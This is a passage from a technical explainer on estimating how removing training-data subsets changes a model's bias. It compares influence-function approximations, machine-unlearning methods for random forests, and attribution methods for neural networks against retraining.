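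| | $R$ of branch A | $R$ of A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| Summed influence | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Second-order expansion | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Newton step | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Retraining | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The first-order estimate for the two branches' records is too low by a factor of five because those records, though only 4% of the data, supply 80% of the curvature for the women's parameter. The second-order expansion is still far off because its series, 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, converges slowly. A subset's share of the records is therefore a poor guide to whether an estimate is accurate.

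The Newton step takes more computation because $H - pH_S$ differs for every subset, so each subset needs its own matrix inversion. Responsibility scores also can no longer be computed by adding up stored numbers. For a logistic regression with 21 parameters this is hardly a problem, since inverting the matrix takes around 9,000 operations. With 1,000 parameters it takes about a billion, and a search over tens of thousands of patterns would become slow.

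### Does summed influence at least rank groups correctly?

A search for the most responsible subset can still work with estimates that are too small, as long as they rank the subsets correctly. Koh and colleagues tested the ranking with logistic regression on five datasets of hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. To try to make the approximation fail, they built 1,700 subsets for each dataset, with between 0.25% and 25% of the training records, and made most of the subsets from records that were alike in some way. Some subsets contained records that had similar values of a feature, formed a cluster, or belonged to a single class. In others, the records all changed the loss on one test example in the same direction.

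They then retrained without each subset and measured the change in the prediction for a test example, in the loss on that example, and in the loss on the deleted records. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means that two lists have the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. But the estimates were consistently too small, sometimes by a lot. They were not reliably too small for subsets whose removal reduced the test loss.

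The Newton step was much more accurate. Its estimates were close to the results of retraining on the datasets where Koh and colleagues computed it, though the error was larger on the hospital data. So most of the error in summed influence came from using the old Hessian, as in the mean example, and little came from the curvature changing as the parameters changed.

The ranking was also accurate for groups that already existed in the data. In the chemical data, the labels came from simple rules written by people. When Koh and colleagues grouped the records by the rule that had labelled them, the rank correlation was 1. When they grouped a dataset of sentence pairs by the crowdworker who wrote them, it was between 0.77 and 0.86.

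The chemical data also show why a large influence is weak evidence of bad labels. Rules that labelled more records had more influence, but a rule's accuracy made no clear difference. Each rule assigned only positive or only negative labels, so deleting the records from a rule that had labelled many of them changed the balance of the classes. This improved predictions for one class and worsened them for the other.

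I expect the correlations to be somewhat lower in a search for bias. The largest subsets in the main experiment were a hundred times the size of the smallest, and larger subsets tend to have larger effects, so size alone puts many pairs in the right order. Size wouldn't help a developer choose between ten patterns that each cover about 6% of the data. The experiment also didn't measure a gap between groups.

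### When the ranking fails

Koh and colleagues proved that neither the good ranking nor the underestimation has to hold. Their clearest case is a subset that consists of $k$ copies of one record. The Newton step then equals the summed influence multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1 - kh}$$

where $h$ is the record's *leverage*, the share of the total curvature in the record's own direction that one copy supplies. With 20 copies and a leverage of 0.01, the factor is 1.25, as in the mean example. With 20 copies and a leverage of 0.04, it is 5. Suppose the summed influence is 0.30 for the first group and 0.10 for the second. The Newton step changes these to 0.375 and 0.50, so the second group should have ranked first.

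In this special case the factor is never below 1, so summed influence can understate the effect but not overstate it. With a mixture of records, even the sign can be wrong. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gap changes by 0.6 per unit of the first and −0.2 per unit of the second. If the first-order shift from deleting a subset is (−0.1, −0.4), the estimated change in the gap is −0.06 + 0.08 = +0.02, so deletion appears to widen the gap. But if the subset supplies half of the curvature for the first parameter and almost none for the second, the Newton step doubles the first shift and leaves the second almost unchanged. The estimated change is then −0.12 + 0.08 = −0.04, so deletion narrows the gap.

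Koh and colleagues produced both kinds of failure on synthetic data. They also proved limits, for certain cases, on how far the influence estimate can differ from the Newton step, but these limits were very loose with the weak penalties in their experiments. The actual results were much more regular than the theory guaranteed, and Koh and colleagues leave the reason open.

### Second-order group influence

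Basu and colleagues keep one more term of the series than summed influence does. As in their first-order formula, they spread the weight of the deleted records over the remaining ones, so that the weights still add up to 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the relative change in the weight of each record in $S$, so that $\varepsilon = -1$ removes the subset. The shift in the parameters is then

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon\,\theta^{(1)} + \varepsilon^2\,\theta^{(2)} + \dots$$

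Setting the gradient of the reweighted loss to zero and matching the powers of $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\theta^{(1)} = -\frac{1}{1-p}\,a, \qquad \theta^{(2)} = \frac{p}{1-p}\left(I - H^{-1}H_S\right)\theta^{(1)}$$

This leaves out the third derivative of the loss, which is zero for squared loss and which Basu and colleagues assume to be small otherwise. At $\varepsilon = -1$ the first term changes sign and the second doesn't, because $(-1)^2 = 1$. The estimate for removal is therefore

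$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{1-p}\,a - \frac{p}{(1-p)^2}\left(I - H^{-1}H_S\right)a = \frac{1-2p}{(1-p)^2}\,a + \frac{p}{(1-p)^2}\,H^{-1}H_S\,a$$

The paper's main theorem adds $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$ without changing their signs. Reversing the sign of the total, as we can with a first-order influence, gives a correction in the wrong direction. The paper's later formula for choosing influential groups has the constants derived here.

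When $p$ is small, this estimate is almost the same as the first two terms of the Newton series, $a + pH^{-1}H_S\,a$. It is more accurate than those two terms for a large subset with typical curvature. If $H_S = H$, the correction disappears and the estimate is $a/(1-p)$, which for the mean gives the exact value, 0.25, instead of 0.24. It is hardly more accurate when a small subset dominates one direction. For the two bank branches, it gives a responsibility of 0.37, compared with 0.36 from the Newton series and a true value of 1.

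Gopher uses this second-order estimate in its search, but the formula in the paper contains an error. Pradhan and colleagues print it as

$$\frac{1}{n-|S|}\,I^{(1)} + \frac{|S|}{n-|S|}\left(I - H^{-1}H_S\right)I^{(1)}$$

where $I^{(1)}$ is the sum of the members' influences before any division by $n$. The first term is equal to $\theta^{(1)}$, as it should be. The second term needs another factor of $1/(n-|S|)$ to equal $\theta^{(2)}$. With 1,000 records and 50 deletions, the printed version makes the correction 950 times too large. The same formula appears in the version that Pradhan and colleagues published at SIGMOD. It is probably only a slip on the page, since code with this mistake would have produced wild estimates, and the experiments found the second-order estimates to be the most accurate.

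Basu and colleagues compared their estimate with retraining, using logistic regression on synthetic data and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They removed between 1.6% and 60% of the training data and mostly looked at the effect on one misclassified test example. They measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which reflects how close the points are to a straight line when the estimated effects are plotted against the actual ones.

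For random groups of digits, the second-order term made little difference when the groups were small. When more than 36% of the data was removed, the correlation was almost always more than 40% higher than with the first-order estimate. For coherent groups, whose members all belonged to one class, the correlation improved by at least 15% at every group size. The members of a coherent group push the parameters in the same direction, while the effects of a random group's members largely cancel out. Gopher's patterns are coherent by design, so the result for coherent groups is more relevant to bias, although the experiment measured the effect on only one test example.

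The extra term also makes it harder to choose the best group of $k$ records. With summed influence, we can rank the records and take the top $k$. In the second-order estimate, the value of a record depends on which others are in the group. Basu and colleagues therefore give every record a weight $w_i$ and solve a quadratic programme:

$$\max_w\ c_1\,w^\top b + c_2\,w^\top B\,w \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero weights}$$

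The list $b$ contains the separate effect of each record, and the matrix $B$ contains the effects of pairs. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ come from the formula above, and $c_1$ reaches zero when the group is half of the data. Basu and colleagues replace the limit on the number of nonzero weights, which makes the problem hard, with a limit on the sum of the weights' absolute values. They then improve the weights step by step.

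On synthetic data with 20,000 records, the groups that this method chose had a higher second-order influence than the top $k$ records, especially when the groups were large. However, this is unsurprising because the method chooses groups by maximising second-order influence. Retraining without the chosen groups would have been a stronger test. The method also gives a developer only a list of records, without a pattern that describes what they have in common.

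### Rescaled influence

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct each record separately and then add up the results. For each record they take the Newton step for deleting that record alone. In logistic regression this only requires dividing the record's influence by $1 - h_i$, where $h_i$ is its leverage:

$$\Delta_{\text{rescaled}} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{a_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = \hat{p}_i(1-\hat{p}_i)\,x_i^\top (nH)^{-1}x_i$$

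Here $a_i$ is the first-order shift from deleting record $i$, and $\hat{p}_i$ is its predicted probability. Leverage is high when a record has unusual features and the model is unsure about it. A record with a leverage of 0.5 supplies half of the curvature in its own direction, so deleting it has twice the effect that ordinary influence predicts. With the correction, each record still has one stored number and a pattern's score is still a sum, which preserves the main advantage of influence functions.

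Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this on five classification tasks with images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. Rescaled influence was close to both the Newton step and retraining in nearly every case, while ordinary influence was usually too small. On a task that involved telling cats from dogs, ordinary influence also ranked the subsets wrongly, because its error depended on how the researchers chose which records to remove. Rescaled influence stayed accurate on that task but was less accurate on some of the sound data.

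These models had many parameters for the amount of data. The dog and fish task, for instance, had 2,048 features and only 1,800 training images, so a single image could have high leverage. When the researchers increased the penalty on large parameters, the two estimates converged, because the penalty added curvature that deleting training data could not remove.

Rubinstein and Hopkins also offer an answer to the open question about rankings. If most records have similar leverage, rescaling multiplies every estimate by roughly the same number, so ordinary influence gives estimates that are too small but ranks the subsets correctly. This is convincing for models with many parameters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Without a penalty, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, and a penalty only lowers them. Koh and colleagues' hospital data had 20,000 records and 127 features,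 so the average leverage was below 1%, and rescaling would barely change a typical estimate. For large subsets of such data, the missing curvature has to come from the records' combined effect, as it does for the mean.

The same arithmetic limits how much rescaling can help with bias in credit data. German Credit has 1,000 records and 20 features, so the average leverage is around 2%, or a few per cent once the software gives each category its own column. For the two bank branches, every woman's record has a leverage of 1%, and rescaling leaves their joint responsibility at 0.20.

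Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a limit on how far rescaled influence can differ from the Newton step, assuming that different records' gradients and Hessians point in nearly unrelated directions. The limit grows with the square of the number of deleted records, and it applies only up to a maximum number of deletions. In the bank example that maximum is 49 records, but the branches hold 80. Gopher examines subsets defined by patterns such as "female, under 30". The records in such a subset share features, so the assumption of nearly unrelated directions is least likely to hold for them.

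Rescaling is more useful for finding individual bad records. In one experiment, the researchers added a mislabelled image to the training data, such as a car labelled "truck", and estimated how much removing it would change the model's prediction for that image. Ordinary influence tended to underestimate the change, and rescaled influence came much closer.

### Adding the curvature of the target

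The corrections so far improve the estimate of how far the parameters move. But the chain rule also treats the quantity of interest as a straight line, which causes a separate error. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct that error and leave the parameter shift at its first-order value:

$$F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}} \approx \nabla F^\top a + \frac{1}{2}\,a^\top H_F\,a$$

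Here $H_F$ is the Hessian of the target, which can be any smooth function of the parameters. Since $a$ is a sum over the deleted records, the second term splits into a contribution from every pair. For logistic regression, the contribution of two records is proportional to

$$(\hat{p}_1 - y_1)(\hat{p}_2 - y_2) \times \text{similarity of their features}$$

The first two factors have the same sign if the records have the same label and opposite signs if they don't. When the target is a loss, two similar records with the same label are therefore partly redundant, and adding both helps less than the sum of their separate scores. Two similar records with different labels complement each other, because together they indicate where the boundary between the classes lies.

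Heo and colleagues compared the estimate with retraining for six combinations of dataset and model, using one logistic regression and five neural networks. For each combination, they usually built 50 groups of 400 records, each made up of a randomly chosen record and the records with the most similar predictions. The target was the average loss on test data. The new estimate had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six cases, beating summed influence by up to 0.67. Summed influence ranked the groups well on handwritten digits, but its correlation was close to zero on some of the harder tasks. All the groups for a given task had the same size, so differences in size couldn't improve the ranking.

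Adding the correction from Basu and colleagues to the new term made the results unstable, with the correlation either changing little or falling substantially. Heo and colleagues explain that the minimum of a neural network's loss may not move smoothly as the weights of the records change, so a second-order expansion of that movement is unreliable. Logistic regression doesn't have this problem, and the two corrections address different errors, so it is reasonable to use both for a model of that kind.

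They also used the estimate to choose training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. From a pool of about 270,000 examples, they selected 5% for each of seven tasks. The average score after training was 66.85, compared with 63.00 for a random selection and 57.31 for the examples with the highest separate influence. In smaller experiments with images, ranking by separate influence had selected examples from only a few classes.

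It's less clear how much the new term would help with a fairness gap. A trained model's test loss is usually near its minimum, where the slope is small and the curvature accounts for much of any change. The slope of the gap is often larger because training doesn't minimise it, so the first-order term matters more. The gap's curvature can also have either sign, because an average predicted probability curves upwards for people below 50% and downwards for people above it, and the gap subtracts one group's average from the other's. Two similar records with the same label therefore aren't necessarily redundant in their effects on bias.

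For large shifts, a second-order term can make the estimate worse. In the earlier example, the straight-line estimate of a woman's chance of repaying was 140% instead of 98%. Including the curvature at her starting point raises the estimate to 169%. A developer who wants accurate estimates for a short list of patterns can avoid this problem by taking the Newton step for each pattern and measuring the gap directly.

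### How the estimates compare on bias

Pradhan and colleagues tested three estimates of how much a model's bias changes when a subset of its training data is deleted, which is the quantity Gopher requires. The estimates came from summed influence, second-order influence and a single step of gradient descent. Pradhan and colleagues used German Credit with a logistic regression, a small neural network and a support vector machine, and measured bias by statistical parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity. For each combination of model and bias measure, they deleted subsets, retrained the model, and recorded how far each estimate was from the actual change in bias.

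Second-order influence estimates were the closest to the results of retraining. Summed influence had larger errors, which Pradhan and colleagues attribute to correlations between the deleted records. The gradient method was also less accurate, because it takes only one step instead of continuing to the new minimum. The differences between methods were clearest for subsets with a large effect on bias. Where the parameters changed little, second-order influence nearly matched retraining.

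The same paper's method section says the opposite, that the gradient step is more accurate than even second-order influence, and cites these experiments for details. The published version repeats the claim. The experiments are stronger evidence, and we would expect a method that ignores curvature to be less accurate, although the two methods also differ in how they calculate the gap.

The errors grow with the size of the effect, which is a problem for a search meant to find the subsets with the largest effects. The final retraining corrects the scores of only the reported patterns, so an underestimated subset like the two bank branches could drop out of the search unnoticed.

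## How is the effect computed for random forests?

The estimates so far all use gradients, which decision trees don't have. For random forests, Surve and Pradhan use *machine unlearning*. They update the trained forest to match one trained without the subset, then measure the updated forest's bias directly.

### Why a decision tree has no gradient

Suppose a decision tree first asks whether an applicant is under 38, and ten young borrowers from the training data reach the next question:

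| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Renting, low savings | 0 | 2 |
| Renting, high savings | 1 | 2 |
| Owning, low savings | 1 | 1 |
| Owning, high savings | 3 | 0 |

Training picks the question that best separates the borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. The Gini index is a common measure of this separation. If a fraction $q$ of a group repaid, the group's impurity is $2q(1-q)$, which is zero when everyone had the same outcome. The index is the average impurity of the two groups that a question creates, weighted by their size. The question about renting has a lower index (0.32) than the one about savings (0.42), so the tree uses the renting question. One of the five renters repaid, so the tree predicts a 20% chance of repaying for every young renter.

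Suppose we gradually reduce the weight of the two renters with high savings who defaulted. The prediction for young renters rises from 20% to 25%. When the two borrowers have half their original weight, the two questions tie, and below that the tree uses the savings question instead. The prediction for a young renter with high savings then jumps from 25% to 80%, and it reaches 100% when the two borrowers are removed. An influence function would extrapolate from the slope at full weight, with the question held fixed, and predict 28% for their removal.

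The choice of question either stays the same or jumps to a different one, so it has no slope. Training also picks one split at a time instead of minimising a single loss, so there is no point where an overall gradient is zero, which was the starting point for deriving influence functions. Averaging over many trees makes the jumps smaller but doesn't remove them.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

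Researchers developed machine unlearning mainly for privacy. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to delete their data, but a model trained on the data still reflects it. Retraining solves this at a high price. Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests*, call an unlearning method *exact* if it is as likely as retraining to produce any given model. For training data $D$ and a subset $T$, this means

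$$\Pr[\text{Unlearn}(\text{Train}(D), T) = h] = \Pr[\text{Train}(D \setminus T) = h] \quad \text{for every model } h$$

*Approximate* unlearning only requires the probabilities to be close. Under one definition, the ratio of the two probabilities must lie between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$ for every set of models. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they can differ by about 10%, and $\varepsilon = 0$ is exact unlearning.

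Training a forest involves random choices, so two forests trained on the same data differ. The definition therefore compares probabilities. Brophy and Lowd write that deleting records from their forests gives "exactly the same model" as retraining, but they prove only that the two models have the same distribution.

The Newton step can also serve as approximate unlearning. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) describes a method that takes one such step and adds noise to mask the remaining error. The noise protects privacy but would only make a measurement of bias less precise.

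Approximate methods also try to match the predictive performance of retraining but ignore its effect on fairness, as Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fair Machine Unlearning*. Two equally accurate models can differ in bias, so an approximate method needs a separate test before anyone uses it to score bias. An exact method, by definition, produces models with the same average bias as retraining.

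### How a DaRE forest deletes records

Brophy and Lowd's exact method is a type of random forest called DaRE, short for "data removal-enabled". It differs from an ordinary forest in three main ways:

- The questions near the top of each tree can be random. In the example, the algorithm could have picked age at random, and then a random cut-off between the lowest and highest ages. It replaces such a question only if all the remaining records fall on one side.
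- Each lower node keeps counts for every question it considered, namely how many records fall on each side and how many of those repaid. For a numerical feature, it considers only a limited number of random cut-offs, typically 5 to 25.
- Each leaf, where a branch ends, keeps a list of its training records.

The counts are enough to recalculate the Gini index after a deletion:

| Borrowers left at the node | Index for renting | Index for savings | Question |
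|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.32 | 0.42 | renting |
| Nine, without one low-savings renter who defaulted | 0.34 | 0.44 | renting |
| Eight, without the two high-savings renters who defaulted | 0.37 | 0.19 | savings |

To delete the low-savings renter, DaRE updates the counts at the top of the tree and follows the branch for applicants under 38. There it updates the counts and recalculates both indices without looking at any other record. Whether the applicant rents is still the better question, so DaRE continues to the renters' leaf, removes the borrower from its list, and raises the predicted chance of repaying from 1 in 5 to 1 in 4. It does not visit the branch for older applicants.

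Deleting the two high-savings renters makes savings the better question at the node. DaRE collects the eight remaining records from the leaves below that node, splits them by savings and rebuilds that part of the tree. The first question and the branch for older applicants do not change.

For numerical features, the best cut-off always lies between two neighbouring values whose records have different labels, so DaRE considers only such cut-offs. If a deletion disqualifies a cut-off, DaRE draws a new one at random. Brophy and Lowd prove that every possible set of cut-offs is then as likely as it would be after retraining, which is the main step in showing that the method is exact.

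### Memory, speed and the size of the subset

The counts take up a lot of memory. On Adult, a DaRE forest needed 252 megabytes, compared with 18 for an ordinary forest of the same size. Including the training data, which both need for retraining, the DaRE forest used 8.3 times as much memory. Across 14 datasets, this ratio ranged from about 6 to 26.

In return, DaRE without random layers deleted an average of 257 records in the time it took to retrain once. The average hides a range from 6 to more than 12,000. Adding random layers raised it to as much as 1,272, usually at a cost of less than one percentage point in test error. (Surve and Pradhan cite this 1% as the effect of deleting a record. Brophy and Lowd measured it before deleting anything, by comparing forests with and without random layers.)

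These figures are for deleting one record at a time, and the speed-up shrinks as the subset grows. The records in a larger subset follow more paths down each tree and are more likely to change a split near the top, which forces DaRE to rebuild a large part of the tree. If the first split changes in every tree, DaRE is no faster than retraining. When Brophy and Lowd picked records whose deletion caused a lot of rebuilding, the average speed-up without random layers fell from 257 times to 52 times. I expect deleting patterns to be slower than deleting random subsets too, because similar records tend to support the same splits.

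Because the average speed-up over retraining is 257, deleting records one by one saves no time once the subset has more than 257 records. A pattern that covers 5% of Adult's training data matches about 1,600 records. Deleting them as a batch is faster because DaRE then rebuilds each node at most once. Even so, *DynFrs* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found that DaRE's running time on a large physics dataset grew in proportion to the number of records deleted.

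Surve and Pradhan give the same formula for the time to delete a subset as Brophy and Lowd give for a single record. This underestimates the time, because the formula covers one path down the tree and 50 records can follow up to 50 paths. Surve and Pradhan also don't report how long their searches would have taken with plain retraining. Brophy and Lowd trained a DaRE forest on Adult in 6.8 seconds on a different computer, so FUME's 688-second search took about as long as 100 retrainings. A search usually tests many more than 100 subsets, so unlearning probably saved time, but it is unclear how much.

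A search must also restore the forest after each trial, which a company deleting a customer's data never has to do. *Fairness Debugging of Tree-based Models using Machine Unlearning*, a poster by Surve, shows subsets being unlearned one at a time and then relearned. DaRE can add records as well as delete them, but adding them back may involve new random choices, so the restored forest can differ slightly from the original. Using a fresh copy of the original forest for each trial would avoid this.

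### FairDebugger's test against retraining

FairDebugger computes $\varphi$ from the bias of the unlearned forest instead of the bias of a retrained one. It measures the gap directly, so it doesn't need a smooth approximation to the gap.

To check how closely unlearning matches retraining, Surve and Pradhan took 1,000 random subsets of German Credit and 1,000 coherent ones, meaning subsets that a pattern describes. The subsets fell into three size ranges of up to 5% of the data, 5% to 15%, and at least 30%. For each subset, they plotted the bias after unlearning against the bias after retraining, so perfect agreement would put every point on the diagonal. With bias measured by predictive parity, most points are on or near the diagonal in all three ranges. Surve and Pradhan conclude that the two values are almost the same even for large subsets, and report similar results for statistical parity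 and equalised odds.

Their method section is less favourable. It reports that the estimates are correct for subsets of up to 5% but differ from retraining by up to 25% in either direction for subsets of 5% to 15%. The FUME paper repeats the "up to 25%" figure and prints only the plots for the 5% to 15% range, which is also the range the main searches cover.

Neither paper explains what the 25% is a percentage of. If it refers to the bias that remains after the deletion, the percentage error in a responsibility score can be much larger. Suppose the original gap is 0.10 and retraining without a subset leaves a gap of 0.08, so $R = 0.2$. An estimate of the remaining gap that is off by up to 25% could range from 0.06 to 0.10, so the estimate of $R$ could range from 0.4 down to 0.

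The plots can hide such errors because they compare the remaining bias instead of the change in bias. If most subsets have little effect, even a method that always predicts no change will put most points near the diagonal. A correlation between the estimated and actual changes, like the one Koh and colleagues calculated for influence functions, would be a stronger test, but neither paper reports one.

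Since DaRE is exact, the unlearned forest and the retrained forest are two random draws from the same distribution, so the differences between their gaps could be due to chance. Retraining twice with the same subset removed would show how much the gap varies by chance. Surve and Pradhan don't report that comparison.

Chance alone doesn't explain why the small subsets agreed better. Perhaps each retraining reused the original forest's random numbers, which would reproduce nearly the same forest only if few records were deleted. The code for deleting whole subsets may also be slightly inexact.

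If the differences are random, unlearning may measure the removal effect more precisely than a single retraining, because the unlearned forest keeps many of the original's random choices and less of the difference between the two gaps comes from chance. The score still depends on which forest the developer started with, so averaging over several forests would also help.

The scores also describe a DaRE forest, which may not be the model a bank uses. On Adult, DaRE's accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 86.3% for a standard forest, but similar accuracy doesn't guarantee a similar gap between women and men. A bank with a standard forest should check that the DaRE version has about the same bias before relying on the scores.

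### Trial removals and deletion requests

HedgeCut, another type of forest, prepares for deletions during training. It identifies the splits that a small number of deletions can't change, and stores alternative subtrees for the others. *An Investigation on Learning, Polluting, and Unlearning the Spam Emails* (2021) cites a reported time of about 100 microseconds per deletion. That speed suits a company handling occasional deletion requests, but HedgeCut can remove only about 0.1% of the training data. On the Adult dataset this is about 33 records, far fewer than the roughly 1,600 in a pattern that covers 5% of the data.

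*Machine Unlearning* introduced a more general method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). It divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions, for example by a vote. To delete one record, SISA retrains only the model for that record's shard, which is 20 times faster than full retraining if there are 20 shards. It can also save each model at several stages of training and restart from the last stage before the record was added. *Machine Unlearning* notes that decision trees don't benefit from these saved stages, because new data can change the tree from the first split onwards.

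SISA is exact, but it doesn't suit a search through patterns. If it divides the 1,000 records of German Credit at random among 20 shards, deleting a pattern with 50 records will affect about 18 of the shards, and almost all the time saved is lost. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) notes that SISA can be faster when the developer knows in advance which groups are likely to ask for deletion. But a search tests thousands of overlapping patterns, and no single division of the data can suit them all. Each model would also learn from only 50 records, so the combined classifier's bias might be very different from the one the developer wants to explain.

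DynFrs is a more promising option. It uses each record in only a fraction of the trees, such as 10%, which makes deleting a single record about 100 times faster than retraining an ordinary forest. Most of that advantage disappears for a pattern with 50 records, because nearly every tree contains at least one of them. But DynFrs also postpones work. When a split needs to change, it marks the node and rebuilds only the paths that later predictions use. Measuring bias requires predictions only for the people in the test set, so parts of the trees could stay unbuilt. In tests by Wang and colleagues, DynFrs was the only method whose running time levelled off for large batches. They measured accuracy and speed but not bias.

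Surve and Pradhan say FUME could work with other kinds of models if it used a different unlearning method, but their experiments cover only random forests. Other recent bias research uses unlearning for different purposes. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses it to repair vision models, for example by weakening a learned association between gender and smiling. Avksientieva (2025) studies whether a model's decisions are harder to overturn for some subgroups than for others, and uses unlearning as one way to overturn them.

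## Do the estimates hold for neural networks and language models?

We can usually calculate an influence estimate for a neural network because, unlike a decision tree, it has gradients. But the estimate is often a poor prediction of what retraining would show. The influence formula describes how the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss moves when we delete some records, and a neural network's loss isn't bowl-shaped. Newer methods therefore follow the whole training process or learn from many retrained models.

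### Why the formula breaks down

A neural network's loss usually has many minima, and training can approach different ones depending on the random starting parameters and the order of the records. A network retrained without a subset can end up near a different minimum from the original, so part of the change in its gap may not be due to the deleted records.

Developers also often stop training before the loss reaches any minimum, partly to avoid overfitting. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains how this causes errors in the influence function's estimates. Training makes fast progress in directions where the loss curves steeply and slow progress where it is nearly flat. The influence function divides by the curvature, so it predicts the largest shifts in the flat directions, where the network's parameters have barely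 moved if training stops early.

The third problem is that the curvature can be zero or negative in some directions, so the Hessian is not *positive definite*. If it is zero, the Hessian has no inverse, and if it is negative, the formula moves the parameters the wrong way. The usual repair, *damping*, adds a number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction:

$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{n}(H + \lambda I)^{-1} g_S$$

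Adding $\lambda I$ to the Hessian $H$ makes every curvature positive if $\lambda$ is large enough. But $H + \lambda I$ is the Hessian of a different loss, which adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2$ for moving away from the original parameters $\theta^*$. Retraining doesn't include that penalty, so the damped formula predicts the result of a different experiment. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this kind of mismatch.

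Bae and colleagues show that damping can nevertheless make sense as a substitute for limited training time. If training takes $K$ steps of size $\eta$ in a direction with curvature $\sigma$, each unit of gradient moves the parameters by about

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma + \lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\eta K}$$

With 100 steps of size 0.1, the matching $\lambda$ is 0.1:

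| Curvature | Undamped formula | 100 training steps | Damped formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| −0.01 | −100 | 10.5 | 11.1 |

The damped formula is roughly right in every row, while the undamped one is wrong by a factor of 100 in the third row and has the wrong sign in the fourth. However, researchers often choose $\lambda$ by hand, and with $\lambda$ = 0.01 the damped estimate in the third row would be 91, about nine times too large.

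### Early failures on small networks

Basu and colleagues tested group influence on a network with two hidden layers, trained on the MNIST digits with a damping of 0.01. The first- and second-order estimates were both too small at every group size, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining. The second-order term, which had helped greatly with logistic regression, improved the correlation only marginally. This held for both random and coherent groups. Koh and Liang had earlier found a satisfactory correlation for a damped network, but only for the few most influential individual records.

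Gopher's underestimates for the ten-node network on Adult fit the same pattern, so the formula can fail even for small networks.

### Learning from many retrained models

One way to avoid assumptions about the loss is to retrain many times and fit a simple model to the results. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained image classifiers on random halves of a training set and recorded each classifier's output for a given test image. They then used linear regression to predict the output from the list of records in each half:

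$$\text{predicted output} = w_0 + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{half}} w_i$$

The weight $w_i$ estimates how much record $i$ raises the output. A penalty sets many weights to zero, because a prediction is unlikely to depend on every training image.

The main drawback is the large number of training runs. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the images. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so training them all would take about a week on a machine with eight. A developer could reuse the same networks for any number of targets, including the gap between women and men, by recording that gap for each network and fitting a regression to it.

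For new random halves of the training data, the correlation between the regression's predictions and the average output of retrained networks was above 0.99. Deleting a pattern is a harder test, because a random half of a bank's records still contains about half of the women under 30. The regression therefore has no examples of training sets without them and has to extrapolate. Ilyas and colleagues found that the predictions still correlated with the results for other kinds of subsets. They also used the regression's weights to choose training images to delete. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, deleting fewer than 200 chosen images, or 0.4% of the training data, was enough to make the classifier get the test image wrong.

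The weights and $R$ measure slightly different things. If we applied the method to bank branches A and B, keeping or dropping each whole branch at random, the regression would average the effect of dropping A over cases with and without B. The result would match A's Shapley value of 0.4 rather than its $R$ of 0.05.

### Following a deletion through the training run

Another way is to retrace a single training run. Each training step moves the parameters using the gradient of a small batch of records, so leaving out a record changes every step whose batch contained it. Later steps then alter the shift this causes. If the parameters are off by $\delta$ before step $k$, they are off by about

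$$(I - \eta H_k)\,\delta$$

after it, where $H_k$ is the Hessian for that step's batch. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each step multiplies the shift by 0.8, so 11% of it remains after ten steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 99% remains. Adding up what is left of the shifts from all the steps gives the estimated change in the final parameters. This is called *unrolling*, and it works even if training never reached a minimum.

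Standard unrolling has to store the parameters from every training step. According to Bae and colleagues, by 2024 nobody had applied it exactly to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides the training run into a few segments, usually three, and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. It needs only a few checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training). With six checkpoints from one run, it requires no retraining and takes about six times as much computation as an influence function.

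The researchers tested SOURCE on networks with between 560,000 and 120 million parameters. For each task, they drew 100 random subsets of the training data, retrained the network on each at least five times, and compared the average results with the estimates. With checkpoints from a single run, SOURCE's estimates consistently had a higher rank correlation with the retraining results than those from influence functions and the other methods tested. When the researchers averaged each method over ten runs, SOURCE had the highest correlation on every task except CIFAR-10.

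SOURCE performed especially well where the influence formula's assumptions are least plausible. In one test, networks were trained for only three passes through data with corrupted labels. In another, they were trained on one dataset and then a second, and the task was to trace their final behaviour back to the first. In these tests, SOURCE with one run typically did better than the other methods averaged over ten runs.

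*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates exactly how a small change in the weight of each training record would affect a chosen measurement of the final model, without approximating the Hessian. It does this by working backwards through the training run, recovering earlier parameters from a small number of stored states. In practice this takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. As with ordinary influence, each record gets a number, and the estimate for a subset is the sum of its records' numbers.

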